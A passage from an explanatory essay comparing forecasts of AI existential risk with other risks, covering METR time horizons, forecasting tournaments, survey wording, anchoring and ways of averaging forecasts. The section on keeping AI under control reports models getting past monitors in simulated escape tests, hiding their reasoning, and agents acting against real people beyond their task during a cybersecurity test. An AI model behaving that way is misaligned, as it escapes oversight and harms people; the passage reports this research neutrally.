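Even people who follow these measurements closely have struggled to predict them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). METR's November figure is close to her original forecast, but the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

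Success on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons inside the companies also doubled every 3.6 months, they would take about 18 months to grow 33-fold. Naam finds that they are growing more slowly, so the delay could be much longer. But the fourth premise allows until 2100, so even a 20-year delay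 would not refute it.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines by how much, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast as it did in any sustained period before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

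Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will soon automate AI research, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. This dispute mainly affects how long people will have to make such AI safe, and has little bearing on whether it arrives by 2100.

### Whether people could keep it under control

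In 2022, XPT participants with low forecasts expected safety research to produce breakthroughs because it was popular. They also thought that governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous, and that developers would always keep a human in the loop. Others worried that companies would put profit first and people might get only a few chances to align a very powerful system. One team cited a forecasting tournament in which participants had underestimated AI's progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

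The disagreement may reflect how people think about complex systems in general. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces differences over existential risk to beliefs about design and emergence. Someone who thinks engineers largely determine how a system behaves will be more confident that they will fix its faults than someone who thinks its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned.

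Recent evidence supports the more worried side. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that alignment is not solved, so developers need to watch what AI systems do. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it causes harm.

The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning and that, when asked, they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected.

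OpenAI researchers find in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better initial training helps models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they lead the researchers to expect that more intelligent models will be harder to oversee through their written reasoning.

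These results don't establish that AI systems seek power, but they mean that people would be less likely to notice in time if one did. There is also some direct evidence of unwanted behaviour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that used their internet access during a cybersecurity test to act against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. It responded quickly to this warning, but an institute can change its own experiments far more easily than a government can regulate every developer.

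The table compares the main objections from 2022 with this evidence.

| Objection in 2022 | Evidence from 2026 | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will stall or take many decades | Time horizons grow about tenfold a year | Much weaker |
| A human will always supervise AI | AI systems often monitor each other, and monitoring is getting harder | Weaker |
| Safety research will solve alignment | Alignment is still unsolved, and agents have acted beyond their tasks | Somewhat weaker |
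| Regulation will come in time | The institute tightened its own tests after an incident | Still open |
| Killing everyone is extremely hard | None | Unchanged |
| An AI would have no reason to pursue remote people | None | Unchanged |

The two unchanged objections concern what would happen after a takeover. The new evidence is a reason to raise the probability of a takeover, and the probability of extinction in proportion, but not the probability that a takeover would kill everyone.

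### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The table gives the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

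| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
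| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median forecast fell by five percentage points, but the debate itself may have caused little of the drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Their explanation supports the view that society will respond to the danger, but the sceptics' arguments may have persuaded almost nobody.

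Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out the claim that the concerned group had put first in its own, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because the sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, and on this view the optimists' argument has many steps too.

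The groups agreed almost exactly on the fourth premise, at least for AI that surpasses humans in most kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long it would take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

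Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still require humans. These views help explain why the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans was centuries later than the concerned group's.

The two groups also had different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents. This makes it plausible that a species could die out without anyone intending it. But many smaller and more widespread animals survived, and humans are both numerous and widespread, so the comparison isn't a good guide to how likely human extinction is.

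The 1,000-year risk on which the two groups agree also includes AI causing the human population to fall by half or average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period.

The two groups can agree that AI is very dangerous over 1,000 years without agreeing that it is the greatest danger, because the other risks also accumulate. The XPT's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach about 41% in 1,000 years, slightly above both groups' figures for AI, although those figures are for a different outcome.

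### Which events would change people's minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best cruxes that will be settled by 2030 is whether METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it did not. But the answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

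The small effect is less surprising than it looks, because two people who expected an event to settle their dispute, and agreed on its probability, would already disagree less. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were also weak cruxes. METR's longer time horizons are important evidence for the fourth premise, but the participants' answers suggest that such evidence would not bring the two groups much closer.

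From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a larger search for useful questions, reported in *Conditional Trees* (2024). In interviews, they asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecasts.

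The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about a shocking event can score low if the event is very unlikely. The table gives the average scores as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Deadline | Score |
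|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people in a country of their money, vote or freedom of movement? | 2030 | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning produce? | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an expensive AI system because it seeks power? | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Can people make pathogens capable of causing extinction? | 2030 | 1.37% |
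| Best-scoring question from popular forecasting websites (success in aligning superintelligence) | – | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The second question has exact thresholds, which would be met if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

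The UK institute's incident resembles the fourth event but does not qualify, because the institute paused and secured its tests rather than disabling a model. The highest-scoring event is itself a disaster, so the evidence most likely to persuade sceptics could come very late.

In this small sample, superforecasters learned most from concrete harms, while experts also gave weight to whether researchers had managed to align advanced AI. This fits the pattern in the 2023 debate, but McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from people's professions or their opinions, because all the experts were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Participants also made difficult forecasts very quickly.

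### Does AI rank first because we know so little?

A rival explanation, which needs none of the five premises, is that researchers know too little about AI to rule out a high risk, so people are free to choose large numbers. Researchers know enough about asteroids to rule out a high risk from them. Ord's table seems to fit this explanation, since even its estimate for unforeseen dangers is far higher than its estimate for nuclear war.

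Ignorance alone doesn't explain the high estimates for AI, because other unfamiliar dangers should then get similar ones. The XPT's superforecasters considered extinction from AI 38 times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, though pathogens capable of killing everyone are also unprecedented. The second premise explains this difference better. The experts on the LEAP panel also treat growing abilities as evidence of danger, since they gave a catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the estimates only reflected a lack of knowledge, learning more about AI should have lowered them.

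Ignorance may still explain much of the estimates' size. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to separate ignorance from evidence. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The *plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The *probability* is 1/3 if you assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones.

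Lohn applies this to the concerned group's initial estimate of 25%. Someone could give that number because a quarter of their evidence points to catastrophe and the rest points to safety, with nothing left unknown. Someone else could give it with only 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety, and 99.6% ignorance. The probability is 25% in both cases because a quarter of the evidence each person has points to catastrophe.

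The same method can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures for two causes show.

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of existential catastrophe (belief) | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Certainty of no existential catastrophe | 19.5% | 79.4% |
| Ignorance | 80% | 20% |
| Plausibility | 80.5% | 20.6% |
| Probability, leaving out ignorance | 2.5% | 0.75% |

AI ranks first by probability and by plausibility, but nuclear war ranks first by belief. A person with these views would give AI the higher number in any ordinary survey, even though they had slightly stronger evidence that nuclear war would end in catastrophe. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a disaster. The surveys and tournaments that compare AI with other causes collected only probabilities, so their results don't show how many respondents hold views like these.

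## How wording, anchors and averaging move the numbers

The form of a question can change people's estimates far more than months of argument did in the XPT. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. Williams, in another summary written with the institute, describes them as college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with a list of unlikely events for comparison.

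### The public's two answers

Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the institute suspected people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. So it gave the same people eight or ten events whose probabilities are known, and asked again.

| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, with examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
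| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Some later accounts give 1 in 30 million as the figure for all causes, but it is the figure for AI.

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude, but the ratio between them changed little. The AI median was 40% of the all-causes median in the first survey and 50% in the second. This suggests that wording affects the size of the estimates much more than their proportions. It doesn't show that the ranking of different risks would stay the same, because Karger gives no matching figures for nuclear war or pandemics.

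The second survey changed both the format and the examples, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people usually see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events like elections. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, though they are the same. Another reader thought the rare examples had the larger effect, and proposed testing this by showing one group percentages with rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group odds with common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

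The institute later removed the least likely events from its list and asked the public again. Several people chose the lowest number available. Karger thinks they may be poor judges of small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the 1 in 15 million figure depends more on where the list ended than on how likely people think extinction is. Someone who picks the lowest number for every cause ranks them all equally, so a list without low enough numbers can hide a real difference between causes.

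But the 5% may not measure people's beliefs any better. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. Asked whether that meant a 0% chance, she said no, maybe 15%.

The institute also asked when humanity would die out, and the public's median answer was the year 2500. If the annual risk were constant, a 50% chance of extinction by 2500 would mean an 11% chance by 2100, about twice the 5% from the first survey. The public also expected only 9 billion more births, which would take until around 2092 at today's rate of about 130 million a year. One reader of Williams's summary guessed that respondents had imagined one or two disasters and written down a year without thinking about probabilities.

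### Would experts react in the same way?

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose that odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI in the tournament would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts would no longer be the more worried group.

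The question about the year of extinction somewhat supports the employee. The superforecasters' median was the year 15,000, which at a constant annual risk implies a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with the 1% they gave directly. The experts' median was 6261, which implies 1.3%, compared with the 6% they gave directly. These differences are factors of about two and five, not hundreds of thousands, and they may not be mistakes, because anyone who thinks this century is unusually dangerous should give a higher figure for 2100 than a constant risk implies. However, the question didn't include a list of rare events, so it isn't a full test.

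Wording sometimes affects experts' answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take 69 years longer.

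### The estimates participants saw first

XPT participants received background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates: 5% four times, 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so these could have acted as anchors.

Participants made their first forecasts in private, and only the AI experts' forecasts fit this explanation. According to Karger, the experts' first median for extinction by 2100 was 6%, close to the number that appeared four times, while the superforecasters' was 0.5%, a tenth of that number. By the end of the tournament, the experts' median had moved away from the anchor, to 3%.

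The experts' existing opinions only partly protect them from anchoring, because those opinions may have come from the same few sources. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. An anchor can also hold estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw Ord's 10% as the pessimists' view and didn't want to go above it.

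Anchors can distort rankings more than wording can, because each question can have a different anchor. Imagine a forecaster who initially thinks AI and nuclear war are equally likely to cause extinction, at 0.5% each. The forecaster then sees earlier estimates of 5% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, and moves halfway towards each on a logarithmic scale, answering 1.6% for AI and 0.22% for nuclear war. The anchors alone have made AI appear about seven times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

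Public forecasting websites have a similar weakness, since participants can see the current estimate and read each other's comments. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a forecaster known as Linch, who distrusts the Metaculus figures for existential risk. Linch thinks one of their own comments arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

### Practice on risks with known answers

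A comparison can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the comparison reduced the error from a factor of more than 20 to about 1.4.

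In 2024 the institute was running a larger experiment based on this idea, led by Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher. Participants estimate small probabilities that the researchers can check, so the researchers can compare ways of asking. Early results from a few hundred people indicated that some methods produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. He hopes to move gradually from easy cases to hard ones, for example from deaths by lightning this year to deaths by lightning in 50 years. The step that matters for AI is the last one, to events with no base rate, where nobody can check whether a method that works for lightning still works.

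The institute has also tested whether rewards improve accuracy. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and asked them questions whose answers would soon be known. The first group had no reward for accuracy, the second earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. Like the first group, XPT participants earned no reward for the accuracy of their main extinction forecasts.

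### How widely forecasters disagree

Individual forecasts in the XPT vary widely around the medians. Grilo analysed the forecasts of superforecasters and experts together, and converted them to annual risks. Converted back to the whole period to 2100, the forecasts for extinction from AI range from 1 in 100 billion, excluding zeros, to 92%. The superforecasters' forecasts alone cover about the same range, some 11 orders of magnitude. For the near future, titotal reports answers from AI experts ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

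The lowest and highest answers each depend on one person, so the middle 90% of forecasts is a better comparison. For AI, that range runs from about 1 in a million to 37%, which is more than five orders of magnitude. For nuclear war, it runs from about 1 in 140,000 to 4%, which is less than four orders of magnitude. Forecasters of nuclear war can at least start from the same arsenals and record of crises.

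The institute's published confidence intervals are much narrower. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the lower end. The interval describes how far the group's median might move if other, similar people had taken part instead, not how much the members agree. A group can have a stable median even when its members' forecasts differ by a factor of a million.

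How much a disagreement has narrowed depends on how it is measured. Between the first and last forecasts of extinction from AI, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but only from 12 to 8 as a ratio. Karger suggests using percentage points to judge whether a risk is below some acceptable level, and ratios to calculate expected damage.

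### Three ways to combine five forecasts

With so much disagreement, the method of combining the answers matters. Suppose five people estimate the chance of extinction from two causes:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0% | 0.05% |
| Bo | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Cem | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Dee | 5% | 1% |
| Eli | 40% | 2% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result *O* back to a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*). Without Ada, the odds for AI are 0.0001, 0.002, 0.0526 and 0.667. Their product is about 0.000000007 and its fourth root is 0.0092, which gives a probability of 0.91%.

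| Method | AI | Nuclear war | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five** | | | |
| Median | 0.2% | 0.5% | Nuclear war |
| Mean | 9.0% | 0.73% | AI |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 0.35% | Nuclear war |
| **Without Ada** | | | |
| Median | 2.6% | 0.75% | AI |
| Mean | 11.3% | 0.90% | AI |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.91% | 0.56% | AI |

The mean depends mostly on Eli, whose 40% is almost nine tenths of the sum for AI. The geometric mean of odds gives an answer ten times lower the same weight as one ten times higher, at least when the probabilities are small. It doesn't work if anyone answers zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

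Leaving Ada out avoids this, but it removes the person least worried about AI and changes the ranking under two of the three methods. Replacing the zero with a tiny number isn't neutral either, because we have to guess the number. If we assume Ada meant one in a million, the combined figure for AI is 0.15%. If we assume one in a trillion, it is 0.009%. Nuclear war ranks first in both cases, but the estimate for AI differs by a factor of 16.

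The best way to combine forecasts depends on the purpose. The mean suits someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right and wants to calculate expected losses, while the median is better for finding a typical opinion if you distrust extreme answers. Bates prefers the geometric mean of odds for estimates of AI risk, though one reader doubted that people's probabilities can be treated like a set of measurements.

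### Combining the tournament's forecasts

In the XPT's data, unlike in the invented example, AI ranks above nuclear war by all three methods. The table gives Grilo's annual extinction risks, calculated without forecasts of exactly zero.

| Statistic | AI | Nuclear war | AI as a multiple of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% of forecasts end at | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 11 million | 0.13 |
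| Median | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 78,000 | 10 |
| Highest 5% of forecasts start at | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 |
| Mean | 1 in 830 | 1 in 4,800 | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 107,000 | 5.8 |

The choice of method changes the estimate for AI by a factor of about 22, but the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk only varies from 5.8 to 10. Among the lowest forecasts, however, nuclear war is about seven times as likely as AI to cause extinction. Ratios involving natural hazards are less stable. Using medians, nuclear war is 20 times as likely as natural hazards other than disease to cause extinction. Using means, it is only 2.5 times as likely, because a few people gave very high figures for natural hazards.

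Leaving out the zeros matters less here than in the example with five people. There were 7 zeros among 163 forecasts for AI and 10 among 161 for nuclear war, so including them would move each median down only a few places in the ranked list of forecasts. Superforecasters gave 14 of these 17 zeros, and Grilo assumes they meant an astronomically low risk rather than no risk.

### Why rankings are steadier than levels

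In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for the others. If one person's figures are all ten times another's, the two still agree on the ratio between any two risks.

We can measure the benefit with the standard formula for the spread of a difference. Let *a* and *b* be the standard deviations of people's estimates for AI and nuclear war in powers of ten, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The standard deviation of the ratio, also in powers of ten, is

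√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

If the forecasts roughly follow a bell curve on this scale, Grilo's figures give about 1.7 for *a* and 1.1 for *b*. With no correlation, the ratio would have a standard deviation of 2.1, so people would disagree more about the ratio than about either risk. With a correlation of 0.8, an illustrative value, the standard deviation would be 1.1. If the typical ratio is 10, about 69% of people would rank AI first with no correlation, and about 83% would with a correlation of 0.8.

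The public's answers fit the same pattern, with the estimates for AI and for all causes falling by similar factors when the wording changed. Dividing every estimate by the same number doesn't change their ranking. But an anchor on a single question can change it, and so can a shared misconception about one cause. If most participants have read the same overconfident argument about AI, their rankings will agree closely and still be wrong.

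## Whether AI stays first when different people are asked

If everyone in a survey has read the same arguments about AI, their agreement is only weak evidence that AI belongs in first place. It would be more convincing if people with other backgrounds also ranked it first. The table lists the main sources that compare AI with other causes, with questions about extinction and existential catastrophe first. Three of the sources are new in this section: two public polls from 2023, by the polling company YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and the World Economic Forum's latest survey of experts on global risks.

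| Group | Year | Outcome | Deadline | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | Joint first with nanotechnology weapons |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | First at the top of its range, last at the bottom |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | First |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | First |
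| XPT specialists in each risk | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | First |
| Public survey alongside the XPT | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Level with nuclear weapons |
| Public, YouGov | 2023 | End of the human race | None | Seventh of nine |
| US public, Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Most likely cause of extinction | None | Far behind nuclear war |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Over 10% dead within five years | 2100 | Behind nuclear weapons |
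| XPT specialists in each risk | 2022 | Over 10% dead within five years | 2100 | First |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Over 10% dead within five years | 2100 | First if AI progress is rapid, unclear if it is slow |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2024 | Over a million dead in a year | Ten years | Fifth |
| World Economic Forum experts | 2025 | Most worrying global risks | Ten years | Fifth |

Every group of researchers and forecasters ranks AI first or joint first for extinction and existential catastrophe, if we use the top of the 2015 range. The public never ranks AI above nuclear war. Researchers and forecasters disagree among themselves about outcomes that most people would survive.

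### Groups that do not put AI first

In YouGov's poll, 70% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI. Asteroids also ranked above AI. A worldwide inability to have children, at 36%, was one of the few dangers that ranked below AI.

These answers are hard to read as probabilities. The 70% and 44% add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have called both causes likely, although humanity can end only once. Only 34% thought extinction likely within the next 100 years. The question about causes had no deadline, so some respondents may expect a nuclear war to end humanity more than 100 years from now, but many probably meant only that it could do so.

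When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. These percentages don't show how far apart respondents thought the two risks were. If everyone thought nuclear war had a 5% chance of causing extinction and AI had a 4.9% chance, nobody would choose AI. In the same study, 66% of respondents said AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction within ten years, and 46% said the same about the next 50 years.

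In the survey run alongside the XPT, the 478 respondents' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 1% for nuclear weapons and 0.001% for AI. For later dates, the medians for the two risks were equal, at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.

Most people have spent little time on these questions, and their estimates vary enormously with the wording. Surveys of the public are still useful as a check on researchers, because few respondents have read the books and papers that researchers have. But the public shares other influences, including decades of news and films about nuclear war.

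The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey covered more than 1,300 people in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society. Among risks over the next ten years, extreme weather worried them most and harm from AI came fifth, mainly because of job losses and military misuse. Of those surveyed, 40% expected global catastrophes from environmental causes within ten years, 18% from geopolitical causes and 12% from technology.

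Nobody asked these experts about extinction, so they could rank extreme weather first here and AI first as a threat to humanity's survival without contradicting themselves. Even so, the survey shows how narrow the other comparisons are. The XPT's organisers did not ask for the probability that any of the Forum's top four threats would cause extinction, so AI was not ranked against them.

### Surveys that ask only about AI

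The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, can't show how AI ranks against the other risks. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and they saw different wordings of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk still used this survey as the benchmark for researchers' opinions in November 2026.

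A researcher who answered 5% for AI might put extinction from nuclear war at 0.1% or at 10%. Comparing that answer with another group's estimate for nuclear war would partly measure how the two groups differ.

In a February survey, 59 people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The question named no cause, so these aren't estimates for AI alone. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median, and nine people answered 70% or more.

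Attendees' expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of this spread. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in a simple linear model.

An audience at Harvard gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were asked nearly the same question as in Grace and colleagues' survey, but were told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The assumption about companies may have raised the answers, as may the large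 improvements in AI since 2023. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably far more worried than average to begin with.

The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers can therefore become more worried quite quickly, whereas months of debate hardly changed the estimates of the XPT's participants.

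### Who answers and who declines

Selection also affected who took part in the XPT. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament's report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Many people in that movement consider AI the most serious threat to humanity. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers found experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

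Many of the experts had attended a meetup, so they had probably heard the same case for AI risk from the same people. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, and they didn't simply copy Ord, the movement's best-known author on the subject. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though his definition of catastrophe is wider.

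The superforecasters are a better test. If 9% of the 88 superforecasters had attended a meetup, that is about eight people. Even if those eight gave the highest forecasts for AI, leaving them out would move the median only four places down the list of forecasts. So ties to effective altruism can't explain why the superforecasters rated extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

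Self-selection may also skew estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, which would raise estimates in that field. Kestin and Soares suggest that researchers who build AI may instead underestimate the danger, because people who feared the technology would have been less likely to choose that career.

Sceptics are also less likely to give a number. Axios reports that Yann LeCun considers any estimate of doom a wild guess. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, also calls such estimates wild guesses but still puts the probability at 10–20%, so lists of estimates include him and leave out LeCun.

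Leaving out sceptics can greatly change a survey's median. If 60 people who put the risk below 1% had answered the Summit's question along with the 59 attendees, the median would have been below 1% instead of 25%. The surveys of AI researchers have a milder form of this problem, since only about 17% of those invited to the 2022 edition replied. The rest may have been busy rather than sceptical, but nobody knows how they would have answered.

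Who is asked, like how the question is worded, affects the size of the estimates more than the ranking of the causes, unless the group is unusually worried about one cause. It is reasonable to suspect that people who attend a talk on AI are unusually worried about AI.

### Do specialists know something that others don't?

One possible explanation is that specialists are more worried because they know more. The Forecasting Research Institute's check of the short-run forecasts showed that the experts had predicted the pace of AI better. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament, is thought to have cost about $60 million to train.

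Whether AI could kill everyone depends on how AI works, but also on weapons, governments, disease and how people would fight back. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of those other factors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects.

A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done very well in a 2023 forecasting contest, gave higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster. Two groups are a tiny sample, but their estimates weaken the claim that good forecasters are always sceptical about AI risk.

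If AI experts were unusually anxious, their estimates should exceed the superforecasters' by more than other experts' estimates do. The table compares the median estimates for 2100 across risks. The pathogen figures come from Williams, and the experts' figure for natural hazards comes from Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
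|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Extinction, natural hazards except disease | 0.0043% | 0.004% | About 1 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
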